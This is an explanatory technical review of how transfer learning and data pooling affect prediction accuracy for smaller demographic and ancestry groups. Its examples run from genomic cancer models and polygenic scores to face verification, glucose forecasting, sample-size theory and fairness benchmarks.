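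The comparison with pooling has two further problems. The transfer model was pretrained on all the European American patients, while the pooled model trained on two thirds of them because the rest were in its test set. The advantage over pooling was also highly significant in a test across the 224 tasks, but the tasks are not independent because the same patients appear in many of them, with different outcomes and time limits.

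Transfer's 11-point advantage over separate models is too large to come only from choosing the best of three. But the separate models were a weak baseline. The network for gene data has about 34,000 weights, and in a task with 43 African American patients, it would have had only about 29 patients to train on. A simpler model might have done better.

### Real differences or noisy estimates?

Gao and Cui also fitted a logistic regression to each group and compared the coefficients. Across the tasks, the correlation between the two groups' coefficients ranged from −0.14 to 0.26, with a median of 0.04. They take this as a sign of concept shift. Taken at face value, this would mean that knowing a gene's effect in European Americans is almost no help in predicting its effect in African Americans.

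Noise could produce the same result. Random error in the estimates lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r(A) × r(B))

Here r is the reliability of a group's coefficients, or the share of their variation that reflects real effects. If the reliability were 50% for European Americans and 2% for African Americans, the observed correlation would be 0.10 even if the effects were identical in both groups. A reliability of 2% is plausible with 200 genes and a few dozen patients, because many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well when there are more coefficients than patients.

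The predictions are more informative than the coefficients. If the true effects were almost unrelated, a pooled model trained mostly on European Americans should do little better than guessing for African Americans. Its median AUC for them was 68%, so most of the useful patterns were probably shared. Some real differences may remain, but we can't determine their size from the coefficients. To estimate the correlation that would result from noise alone, one could randomly split the European American patients into two sets of the same sizes as the real groups and correlate the two sets' coefficients.

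### A follow-up with one transfer method

Gao and Cui (2024), in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*, used only fine-tuning, so they did not choose the best of three methods. Their models took genetic variants and a few facts such as age, sex or smoking, and predicted who had a disease. The source group was always European and had 5,000 to 48,000 people, while the target groups had 1,500 to 3,200. The table gives the neural networks' AUC for the target group.

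| Disease | Target group | Direct reuse | Pooled | Separate | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | East Asian | 54% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Prostate cancer | African American | 58% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Latin American | 55% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
| Alzheimer's disease | African American | 54% | 52% | 53% | 60% |

Fine-tuning performed best on all four datasets, with a statistically significant improvement on each. These results are better evidence for transfer than those of the 2020 study. Most of the gaps remained large, however, since the pooled networks' AUC for Europeans was between 69% and 75%.

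Transfer with logistic regression hardly helped. Gao and Cui say this is because linear models can't represent interactions between genes. But the networks also did better on their synthetic data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of variants plus noise. Logistic regression can represent that rule, so interactions can't explain the difference there. On these data, logistic regression with transfer did slightly worse on average than when trained on the target group alone. A well-tuned transfer method should rarely do worse than that, because it can always learn to ignore the source data, so poor tuning is a likely explanation.

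### Polygenic scores and the ancestry continuum

A polygenic score predicts a trait or disease by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Most of the data behind these scores come from people of European ancestry. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large studies found the scores' accuracy was about 80% lower in African-ancestry cohorts.

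This loss can reflect strong concept shift in the recorded variants even if the underlying biology is much the same. A variant in a score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with one that does, and that link can be weaker in another population. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) examined 52 traits and found that European-trained scores kept 24% of their predictive power in people of African ancestry, 37% in East Asians and 51% in South Asians. Differences in these links and in variant frequency explained 82% of the loss for African ancestry, but only 34% for East Asians and 25% for South Asians.

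Several methods adjust how much they borrow from other populations. As Oselu and colleagues explain, PRS-CSx uses evidence from all populations to identify which variants are likely to matter, but estimates each variant's effect separately for each population. BridgePRS starts with the European estimates and updates them with data from the target population. XPASS estimates how strongly effects correlate between two populations and borrows accordingly. *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* (2025) presents a newer method that allows both the effects and the links between variants to differ between populations.

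Oselu and colleagues warn that a new method can seem better because it had more data or more tuning than the methods it was compared with. They also cite a benchmark in which using data from other populations often helped but sometimes didn't.

Some geneticists object to discrete groups altogether because ancestry varies continuously. Li and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, returned to The Cancer Genome Atlas with TabPFN, a network that predicts a new patient's outcome from example patients supplied at prediction time. One version used only African-ancestry patients as examples. Another used the 100 genetically closest patients, whether White or of African ancestry, and a third added patients with similar tumour data.

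For African-ancestry patients, the first version had the highest average AUC on 6 of 18 tasks, and one of the two borrowing versions had the highest on the other 12. This comparison favors borrowing because it counts the better of two borrowing versions on each task. The third version had a higher average AUC than the first on 10 tasks, a lower one on 6 and the same one, after rounding, on 2. The AUCs also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 19 points.

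Li and Cui prove that the best possible predictor that uses exact ancestry is at least as accurate as the best possible one that uses groups, but note that this does not guarantee the same for a finite sample. In *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models*, Das and Cui (2026) found that the standard TabPFN did badly on simulated data in which genetic effects changed with ancestry. Training it further on 190 artificial tasks with such changes improved its predictions for all four heart and blood-vessel conditions they studied in real patients.

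Genetic distance may be a poor guide to who benefits from a larger group's data. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (2026) reports that a person's genetic distance from the training sample only weakly predicts how accurate a polygenic score is for them, and that socioeconomic measures predict this accuracy about as well.

### Unlabelled faces

Transfer can also work when the target group has no labels. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. They built a test set with about 3,000 people in each of four groups, which they call Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. The group labels are rough because they come from nationality for Indians and Asians, and from commercial software that estimates race for the other two groups. On difficult pairs, four commercial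 systems averaged 90.3% accuracy for Caucasian faces and 81.9% for African faces.

The researchers then trained a network on 468,000 labelled photographs of Caucasians and adapted it to each of the other groups with about 50,000 unlabelled photographs. Ordinary adaptation methods assume that both domains have the same labels, but here each label is a person's identity, and nobody appears in both domains.

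Their method, the information maximization adaptation network, therefore invents identities. It links two photographs if the network finds them similar enough, treats each sufficiently large cluster of linked photographs as one person and trains on these provisional labels. It then minimizes

L(class) + α · MMD² + β · [average H(O|x) − γ · H(O)]

The first term is the loss on labelled Caucasian faces, and the second is the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' features. H is entropy, which is high when probabilities are evenly spread. H(O|x) is low when the network gives one identity most of the probability for photograph x. H(O) is high when the network predicts all the identities about equally often, so keeping it high stops the network from assigning every photograph to the same person.

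| Method | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 90.5% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Matching distributions only | 91.8% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Full method | 93.6% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Full method, stricter loss for clusters | 94.2% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Without adaptation, accuracy on Caucasian faces was 94.8%. Matching the distributions raised accuracy by only about 1.3 points on average, which fits earlier evidence that alignment alone is often not enough. Most of the improvement came from the provisional identities. Wang, Deng and colleagues don't report the adapted networks' accuracy on Caucasian faces, so it is unclear whether one adapted network could serve everyone without levelling down.

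They also compared a network trained on 3,500 people from each of the four groups with networks trained on 7,000 people from a single group. Despite training on half as many people from each group, the mixed network was better for Indian faces (93.0% against 90.4%) and slightly better for Caucasian and African faces. It was slightly worse for Asian faces (90.6% against 91.3%).

### Glucose predictions for individuals

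Transfer can also target a single person. In *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) used sensor readings from 101 White and 104 Black people with type 1 diabetes to predict their blood glucose an hour ahead. For each participant, they trained 11 networks, each on data from 100 other people, with the White share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then fine-tuned each network on the participant's own readings and tested it on that person's last week of data. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in mmol/L.

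| Method | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change in an hour | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Network trained on own readings only | 2.54 | 2.63 |
| Trained on Black participants | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| Trained on White participants | 2.01 | 2.06 |
| Trained on Black participants, then fine-tuned | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| Trained on White participants, then fine-tuned | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Using other people's data improved predictions far more than matching those people by race did. A network trained only on a person's own readings did worse than a prediction that the readings would not change, while a network trained entirely on the other racial group had an error at least 14% lower than that no-change prediction.

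Before fine-tuning, switching from all-Black to all-White training data increased the error for Black participants relative to White participants by 0.04 mmol/L (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.08, p = 0.02). After fine-tuning, the relative increase was 0.02 mmol/L (−0.01 to 0.05, p = 0.20). Thomsen and colleagues conclude that transfer mitigated the disparity, but the evidence is weak because the second interval still includes 0.04. They also consider the differences unlikely to matter clinically. Age mattered much more, as the error was still 0.41 mmol/L higher for children than for adults after fine-tuning.

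### Detecting negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when another group's data make predictions for the target group worse. It occurred in the prostate cancer results of Gao and Cui's 2024 study, where the pooled network had an AUC of 60% for African Americans, compared with 67% for a network trained on their data alone. But fine-tuning, which used the same European data, reached 74%. With logistic regression, pooling did no harm (63% with pooling, 61% without). Whether another group's data are harmful therefore depends on the method as well as the groups.

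A simple case shows when borrowing pays. Suppose that a laboratory measurement has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and that we want to know B's average. With 100 people in B and 900 in A, the average of B's sample has a squared error of 100/100 = 1. If the true averages differ by δ, using A's sample average for B has a squared error of

δ² + 100/900

Borrowing is better if δ is below about 0.94 and worse if it is above. Methods that borrow partially can do better than either extreme, but they also do harm if they borrow too much. In Gao and Cui's synthetic data, when the correlation between the groups' genetic effects was 0.80, direct reuse gave an AUC of 71% and a separate network gave 70%. In a population with a correlation of 0.36, direct reuse gave 57% and a separate network gave 67%. Fine-tuning was the best option in both cases.

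Establishing negative transfer, in which one group's data worsen predictions for another, requires comparing models trained with and without those data. In *Artificial Intelligence Design for Race-Based Prostate Cancer Stage Classification With Multilayer Perceptron* (2026), models that used chemical marks on DNA were over 95% accurate for White patients and less than 50% accurate for Asian and African American patients. By contrast, *Framework for Race-Specific Prostate Cancer Detection Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports a difference of only about 1% between White and African American patients for a model that detects the cancer from gene activity. The first result shows that a model failed to carry over when reused directly, but not whether including White patients' data in training would harm a model for the other groups.

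The comparison should use new patients from the target group, and the separate model should be simple enough for the amount of data and tuned as thoroughly as the model it is compared with. The face recognition results for Asians don't quite provide this comparison, because the mixed network was trained on more people from other groups but also on fewer Asians. Comparing it with a network trained on only the same 3,500 Asians would show whether the other groups' data helped.

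Small test sets make it hard to tell whether the larger group's data improves predictions for the smaller one. With 15 patients in each outcome category and a true AUC of 70%, the standard error is about 10 points, so a loss of 3 points would be undetectable. Testing both models on the same patients and repeating the split reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

Averages over many tasks can also hide tasks on which predictions got worse. In Li and Cui's kidney cancer data, replacing the African-ancestry examples with the 100 genetically closest patients raised the average AUC for predicting survival from 59% to 70% when the inputs were microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. The same change lowered the average AUC from 76% to 61% when the inputs were chemical marks on DNA and the outcome was the cancer's progression.

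### Why the direction matters

Transfer from A to B can succeed where transfer from B to A fails. Suppose that the true averages in the laboratory example are identical. Using A's sample average for B cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.11, while using B's for A raises it from 0.11 to 1, because A's sample average is the more accurate estimate. The Ben-David bound doesn't capture much of this difference, because its distance between the groups and its λ are the same in both directions.

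Even with unlimited data, the error can depend on which group's threshold is applied to the other. If 10% of B's members but only 2% of A's had scores between 50 and 60, A's threshold would misclassify 10% of B, while B's threshold would misclassify 2% of A.

Pooling has the same asymmetric effect in real data. In the 224 cancer tasks, adding European American data raised the median AUC for African Americans from 59% to 68%, while adding African American data raised it for European Americans from 70% to 71%. In the prostate cancer data, pooling lowered performance by 7 points for African Americans and did not change it for Europeans.

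The glucose study tested transfer in both directions with equal amounts of data. Training only on the other group increased the error by 0.03 mmol/L for White participants and by 0.01 for Black participants. The sum of these increases, 0.04, was statistically significant, but neither increase was significant by itself, so the study can't establish which direction works better.

For biological reasons, polygenic scores may transfer better from African populations to others than from Europeans to Africans. African populations have more genetic diversity, and their variants tend to be linked only to others nearby on the genome. A marker that works in African populations is therefore likely to be near the variant that affects the trait and may well work elsewhere, whereas a marker found in Europeans can be further away and predict poorly in Africans. If so, collecting more African data could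 also improve predictions for other populations, but experiments with only European source groups cannot test this.

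## How much data does each group need?

Training on data from other groups reduces the random error from a small sample, but adds systematic error if the groups differ. How much data a group needs of its own therefore depends on how different the other groups are, how flexible the model is and how noisy the labels are.

### Choosing a weight for borrowed data

The Ben-David bound limits the error in group B when a model trains on group A. It also has a form for models that train on both groups and minimize a weighted mix of the training errors:

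α · (training error in B) + (1 − α) · (training error in A)

*Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* describes the choice of weight as a trade-off between a small, accurate dataset and a large, inaccurate one. If the groups have n(A) and n(B) people, then with high probability

error in B ≤ lowest possible error in B + C · √[α²/n(B) + (1 − α)²/n(A)] + 2(1 − α) · b

Here b is ½ d(A,B) + λ, where d(A,B) is the distance and λ is the joint error from the original bound. The middle term is the variance, which shrinks as the samples grow. The last term is the bias from the borrowed data, which does not change with the number of members of A.

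C grows roughly with the square root of the VC dimension V, which measures how flexible a class of models is. V is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a score have a V of 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two scores positive and the higher one negative. Linear rules with 200 weights have a V of 200.

The table shows which α gives the lowest limit, leaving out constants and logarithms.

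| Situation | Best α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled data from B | 0 | A's model |
| b is zero | B's share of the data | Pooled model |
| n(B) is below V/b² | Between B's share and 1 | Each member of B counts more than each member of A |
| n(B) is V/b² or more | 1 | Separate model for B |

In the two-threshold example, where the true threshold is 50 for A and 60 for B, the distance is zero and λ is 10%. V/b² is then 1/0.1² = 100, which equals the number of people in B. If B had 25 members, the best α would be about 12%, and each member of B would count about five times as much as each member of A.

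That would be a poor choice here, because any α below one half puts the threshold at 50 and gives 10% error in B, whereas 25 cases from B would reduce the error to about 2%. Like Dwork and colleagues' formula for borrowing, the bound is too conservative for a case this easy.

### The break-even point

Suppose we have enough data from A to estimate A's threshold almost perfectly, and let Δ be the share of B's members who score between A's threshold and B's. Using A's threshold for B then gives B an error of Δ.

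The alternative is to learn B's threshold from n members of B. Their scores are spread evenly, so the distance from the true threshold to the nearest score below it averages about 1/n of the scale, as does the distance to the nearest score above it. A learner that picks the midpoint between those two scores misses the true threshold by half the difference between the two distances. The distances are approximately exponential, and the difference between two such distances also averages 1/n in size. The expected error is therefore about 1/(2n), and separate learning wins on average when

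1/(2n) < Δ, or n > 1/(2Δ)

B needs about 5 cases to break even if Δ is 10 points and about 50 if Δ is 1 point. The chance that B's own threshold is worse than A's is roughly e^(−2nΔ), where n is the number of cases from B, so it is still 37% at the break-even point. Reducing it to 5% takes three times as many cases, about 15 and 150.

Adding features increases V, and these numbers grow roughly in proportion to it. A linear rule with 200 weights would need on the order of 1,000 cases instead of 5, and 10,000 instead of 50. This assumes the model must learn all of B's weights from scratch. If only the constant differs between groups, B can share the other weights with A and needs far fewer cases.

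Label noise also raises the number of cases a group needs. If random mistakes reverse a share η of the labels, the number needed to come within ε of the lowest possible error is roughly V/[ε(1 − 2η)], according to *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026). Noise also makes borrowing less harmful, because a wrong threshold then adds only (1 − 2η)Δ to the error. Together, these effects multiply the break-even number by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is nearly 3 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are. In the general case, with no limit on the noise, the number of cases grows with V/ε². Telling apart rules that differ by 1 point then takes 100 times as many cases as for 10 points, compared with 10 times under the first formula.

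In practice nobody knows Δ beforehand, and estimating it takes the same data from B that would make borrowing unnecessary. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing that a small group's own data is sometimes enough than for setting a minimum sample size.

### Whom to recruit

A larger budget raises the question of which group the new people should come from. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error in group g as

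error in g ≈ σ²/n(g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

where n(g) is the size of the group's own sample and n is the total. The first term covers what a model can learn only from that group, the second covers what it can learn from anyone, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. For example, if two groups share all the weights of a linear model but have different constants, a group's own data are needed for its constant, while everyone's data help with the shared weights.

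If γ(g) is the group's share of the population, the sample with the lowest overall error gives each group a share proportional to

[γ(g) · σ(g)²]^(1/(p+1))

Suppose B is 10% of the population, σ is the same for both groups and p is 1. To minimize overall error, B should make up 25% of the sample. In a sample of 900 people from A and 100 from B, adding one more person from B lowers the overall error nine times as much as adding one more from A. Oversampling a minority can therefore be the best policy even for someone who cares only about average accuracy. The effect is weaker when errors fall more slowly. With a p of 0.2, B's best share is 14%.

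Recruitment costs can also change the best share for each group. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) chooses how many people to sample from each source by maximizing the effective sample size within a budget, and shows that this plan is close to optimal in the worst case. In the example with p = 1, B's best share would fall from 25% back to 10% if its members cost nine times as much to recruit.

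Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets by changing the mix of groups while keeping the total sample size fixed. Overall error was nearly flat across a wide range of mixes but rose sharply at some extremes. On images of skin lesions, this happened when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the sample. Each group's error varied much more, so a designer can often shift the balance between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. Group DRO and giving more weight to small groups helped most when one group was very scarce, but neither helped as much as a better mix of data.

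The fitted values for skin lesions suggest that data from younger patients had almost no effect on the error for older patients, whereas the total amount of data did affect the error for younger patients. If this is right, recruiting an older patient helps both groups, and recruiting a younger one helps mainly the young. The error for older patients would still fall slowly, because the exponent p was 0.20 for them, and halving their error would take 32 times as many older patients.

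However, these estimates are fragile. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot study with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used it to plan a sample of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share of history books ranged from almost zero to 82%. On average, the plans still led to lower error for the worse-served genre than equal or proportional sampling did, but a single pilot study could be badly misleading.

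The formula also assumes that more data never hurts performance. In the skin-lesion collection, one source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving out that source raised AUC on the other sources from 89.0% to 90.5%. The formula fails in a different way in the two-threshold example, where a pooled model's error in B stays at 10% until B makes up half the sample, then drops to zero as A's error jumps to 10%.

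### When a group's share hardly matters

Some groups get equally good predictions whether or not they appear in the data used to retrain a model. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then retrained its last layer on samples in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for old patients was the same whether they made up none or all of the sample. On skin images, accuracy for pictures from one source was almost 10 points lower when the sample included none of them.

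The distance between groups in the model's features, comparing only people with the same label, predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data better than the usual explanations did. Groups that were rare in the original data, or that the original model served badly, often gained nothing. If only the last layer changes, and the probability of any event differs by at most s between the groups' same-label feature distributions, then changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2s plus the change in overall accuracy. Like label-conditional alignment, this measure detects the difference between the groups in the two-threshold example.

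In two large radiology models, balancing the sample by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A hospital with a limited budget might benefit more from collecting a wider variety of images than from balancing its patients by gender.

This does not mean that a group's data are unnecessary. In the main experiments, the original model had already been trained on a random sample of everyone, so a share of 0% meant only that the group was missing from the retraining. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects of the mix were up to ten times as large, although the same groups tended to be sensitive to it. They also compared broad categories such as white and non-white, which can hide differences within each category.

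### Learning many groups at once

Theorists study this question under the name multi-distribution learning. Given k groups, they ask how many training cases are needed to find a model whose worst-group error is within ε of the lowest that any single model could achieve. Group DRO has the same min-max objective.

A fixed plan that samples every group equally may need enough data to learn the whole model from each group. In *On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) showed that choosing the next cases based on earlier results requires far less data. Like Diana and colleagues' method, their algorithm updates both the model and the groups' weights in every round, but it also collects new data each time. It draws one case from the current mix of groups to update the model and one case from every group to update the weights. All the groups share the data used to learn the model, and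 each additional group adds only the data needed to estimate its error.

Haghtalab and colleagues proved this for classes with a finite number of models. For infinite classes with VC dimension V, the best known algorithms still needed more data than the proven lower bound. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed closing this gap as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. Two papers nearly closed it at about the same time. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) came almost as close.

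The table's case totals omit constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison. The example uses 20 groups, V = 200 and ε = 5 points.

| Approach | Order of total sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One group only | V/ε² | 80,000 |
| Equal samples fixed in advance | kV/ε² | 1,600,000 |
| On-demand sampling | (V + k)/ε² | 88,000 |
| On-demand sampling, one fixed model from the class | kV/ε² in the worst case | 1,600,000 |

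The saving can disappear if the result has to be one fixed model from the class, as the last row shows. The efficient algorithms instead return a random choice among several models, as Diana and colleagues' method does.

On-demand sampling also requires returning to the groups repeatedly, which is easy with a database but hard in a clinical study. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, found that a few rounds of sampling can give much of the saving when some model in the class makes no errors. With 100 groups, three rounds reduce the multiplier on V from 100 to about 10. Without a perfect model, about √k rounds are enough for the full saving.

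A more basic limitation is that the theorems guarantee only an error close to that of the best shared model. In the two-threshold example, the best shared threshold has a 5% error, although separate thresholds would do better.

Hanashiro and colleagues allow each group its own model but assume that the same rule is best for everyone. With a constant rate of label noise, they find that the total has to grow at least as

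V/ε + k · min(1/ε², V/ε)

The second term is the number of cases needed to check whether a model is good enough for each group. Counting the model's errors takes about 1/ε² cases, while learning the best rule from that group's data and comparing the two takes about V/ε. With 20 groups and a V of 200, the formula gives 12,000 cases, compared with 80,000 for separate learning. With a V of 10, it gives 4,200 compared with 4,000, so sharing doesn't reduce the data needed, because when the model is simple, confirming that a shared rule works for a group takes as much data as learning the rule again.

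### Intersecting groups

The number of groups rises quickly when attributes combine. A lender might approve equal shares of men and women, and equal shares of each race, but still reject minority women more often. Checking for this requires data on each combination of race and gender. If 10,000 people are spread evenly across the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes, a group defined by one attribute has 5,000 members, a group defined by two has 2,500, and a group defined by all ten has about 10.

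Groups in real data are less even in size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,994 communities with 18 sensitive attributes, such as racial composition. Of the 262,144 possible combinations of these attributes, 1,180 occur, and 1,175 of those contain at most 1% of the sample, or 19 communities. These groups are too small to train a separate model for each. Cai and colleagues learn the division into groups from the data, partly to avoid overfitting small intersections.

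Kim and colleagues instead leave out the smallest intersections. Their method enforces similar distributions of predictions across every single-attribute group, every combination of two attributes, and any full intersection above a minimum size. To avoid training a discriminator for each of these groups, it works as follows:

1. Give each case a +1 or −1 for every chosen group, depending on whether it belongs.
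2. Combine these values into one number, using a set of weights.
3. Train one discriminator to guess that number from the model's prediction, and adjust the weights to make guessing easier.
4. Train the model to predict the label while making the discriminator's task harder.

The weights tend to settle on the group whose predictions stand out most, so one discriminator can do the work of many.

The minimum size has a statistical justification. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the gap in the sample and the true gap, and this limit depends mainly on the size of the smallest chosen group and only weakly on the number of groups. For a group of 20 in the communities data, however, the limit is at least 1.8, although the gap itself can't be larger than 1. A small gap in a sample of that size therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in the population.

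On the communities data, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than one that considered only single attributes. But the measure of subgroup fairness multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the sample, so a subgroup of two communities could have the largest possible gap and still contribute only 0.001. The results are therefore evidence about the larger subgroups. Kim and colleagues found that even lowering the minimum size did not ensure fairness for small ones.

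### How precisely can anyone measure a gap?

Small groups are also hard to test. If a model has accuracy a on n test cases, the approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n]

If a model is 80% accurate on 50 test cases from a group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group is about 80% ± 11 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 6,100 cases in total.

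The measured accuracy gap between two groups includes the uncertainty of both estimates. With 50 cases in each group and accuracies near 80%, the gap's interval is about ±16 points. If one group grows to 950 cases while the other stays at 50, the interval only narrows to about ±11 points. A study would need about 1,100 test cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between accuracies of 80% and 75%.

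Measuring many groups also tends to exaggerate the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. By chance alone, the worst group would have a measured accuracy of about 69% and the best about 90%. A researcher could mistake this for a real gap of about 20 points, and choose another model as fairer only because its worst group scored higher by chance. One way to check is to shuffle the group labels among the test cases many times and see how large a gap appears by chance.

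## Do the gains hold across image and medical tasks?

A method can do well on the one or two datasets its designers chose and fail elsewhere, so benchmarks run many methods on the same data under the same rules. Three large benchmarks of image models reach different conclusions. Iurada and colleagues found that methods borrowed from cross-domain learning made models fairer and outperformed methods designed for fairness. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) found no method significantly better than ordinary training. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that several methods closed gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but that the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. The first two benchmarks share an author, Timothy Hospedales, so their disagreement probably comes from the experiments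 rather than a difference in outlook.

### Fourteen methods on faces and patients

Iurada and colleagues tested 13 cross-domain methods from four families on classification, and a fourteenth method on locating points on a face.

| Family | What it does | Methods | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization | Limits overfitting | LSR, SWAD, RSC, L2D | First on chest X-rays (RSC), joint lead on skin (LSR) |
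| Adversarial training | Hides the group from a discriminator | DANN, CDANN, SagNets | Second on faces (DANN) |
| Feature alignment | Makes the groups' features statistically similar | AFN, MMD, Fish | First on faces (AFN) |
| Self-supervision | Adds a task that needs no human labels, such as judging how far an image has been rotated | RelRot, RelRotAlign, SelfReg | Joint lead on skin (RelRot), second on chest X-rays (RelRotAlign) |

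The researchers compared these with ordinary training and three fairness methods. Group DRO minimizes the worst-served group's loss. FSCL changes which pairs of images a network learns to tell apart. g-SMOTE, from *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, adds synthetic images of the worse-served group.

The largest dataset was CelebA, with 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The groups were men and women, and the labels were 13 attributes that people can judge fairly objectively. Across all 13, AFN raised accuracy for both genders and narrowed the gap between them, and DANN came second. The improvements were small because ordinary training was already accurate. On the two hardest attributes, bags under the eyes and chubbiness, most methods had overall accuracy about the same as ordinary training or slightly higher.

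Different methods led on medical images. RSC, which switches off part of the network's features during training, did best at recognizing COVID-19 in chest X-rays of men and women. The skin task was to recognize malignant conditions in photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images. The two groups were people with the lightest and darkest of its six skin types, and the researchers left out the other four. LSR and RelRot did best, while DANN came sixth among the cross-domain methods, about level with the best fairness method. When the researchers used all six skin types, the leading cross-domain methods raised accuracy for each type. These methods also beat the fairness methods on FairFace, a set of 108,501 faces, where the groups were men and women and the model assigned each face to one of seven racial categories.

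The leading methods on medical images mostly ignore the groups. LSR makes the training labels less certain. With its parameter at 0.2, a malignant lesion counts as 90% malignant and 10% benign, regardless of the patient's group. RSC and RelRot also treat everyone alike. The success of these methods suggests that a network that overfits less makes fewer errors in each group, but it gives little evidence about whether treating groups as domains helps. RelRotAlign does use the groups, by comparing images of people who have the same label but belong to different groups. AFN uses them too, by pushing the average size of each group's features towards the same large value, but some of its benefit may come from the general constraint on feature size.

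The chest X-ray ranking is also very uncertain. The dataset has only 719 images, and a fifth of them, about 144, formed the test set. If half of those, 72, showed women, one image would change the accuracy for women by 1.4 points, which probably explains why many methods had exactly the same worst-group accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for a group of that size is about ±9 points. Iurada and colleagues averaged three runs per result, but repeated training does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few test patients.

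Comparing the best method of each kind also favours the kind with more methods. If all the methods were equally good and their accuracies varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 13 would beat the best of three by 1.6 points on average. AFN's lead on faces is less likely to be due to chance, because it held on average over 13 attributes.

### One score for accuracy and equality

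To rank the methods, Iurada and colleagues proposed a score called Harmonic Fairness (HF). Let G be the number of points by which a method narrows the accuracy gap, compared with ordinary training, and B the change in the best-served group's accuracy. Then

HF = (100 + G)(100 + B) / (200 + G + B)

A method that changes nothing has an HF of 50. In the paper's worked example, ordinary training is 50% accurate for one group and 100% for the other. One method raises the first group to 70.38% and leaves the second at 100%, so G is 20.38, B is 0 and HF is 54.62. Another brings both groups to 79.06%, so G is 50, B is −20.94 and HF is 51.77.

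An older score, the distance to the optimum (DTO), is 29.6 for both methods. It is the straight-line distance from the two groups' accuracies, plotted as coordinates, to the point where both are 100%. HF ranks the method that doesn't lower the better-served group's accuracy higher. A minimax rule would rank the other method higher because its accuracy for the worse-served group is almost 9 points greater.

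HF is less informative about small changes, which are the usual kind. G + B equals the change in the worst-served group's accuracy, W, and when the changes are small, HF is approximately 50 + W/4. The best-served group hardly affects the score. If W is zero, the exact formula becomes

HF = 50 − B²/200

A method therefore scores 49.875 whether it lowers the best-served group's accuracy by 5 points and helps nobody, or raises that group's accuracy by 5 points and harms nobody. The score can't distinguish levelling down from a gain that goes entirely to the better-served group.

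On eye bags, whether RelRotAlign improves on ordinary training depends on the score used. It raised accuracy from 70.15% to 72.29% for the worse-served gender and lowered it from 81.46% to 76.57% for the other, which cut the gap from 11.3 to 4.3 points. HF improved slightly, to about 50.4, but the distance to the optimum worsened from 35.1 to 36.3. Both scores rank RelRotAlign low among the methods.

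### Locating points on a face

Landmark detection means marking particular points in an image. Iurada and colleagues used UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs, with 68 points on each face. The error for a face is the average distance between the predicted and true points, usually divided by the distance between the eyes. A face counts as a success if its error is below 8%. The groups were Black and white people in one experiment, and children up to 10 and adults aged 40 to 50 in the other.

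With ordinary training, the groups' success rates differed by more than 5 points. RegDA, a method developed to locate human joints, did at least as well as AFN, and both did better than DANN. In the age experiment, DANN greatly raised both groups' success rates but widened the gap between them.

Group DRO had a success rate of 0% for both groups, even after an extensive search for good settings, so the groups were equal only because the model failed on both. Iurada and colleagues report that the worst group's loss fell extremely slowly and the method kept concentrating on it, so neither group improved. A detector trained on only one group's faces should still find some of that group's landmarks, so this looks like a failure of optimization rather than a result of protecting the worst-served group.

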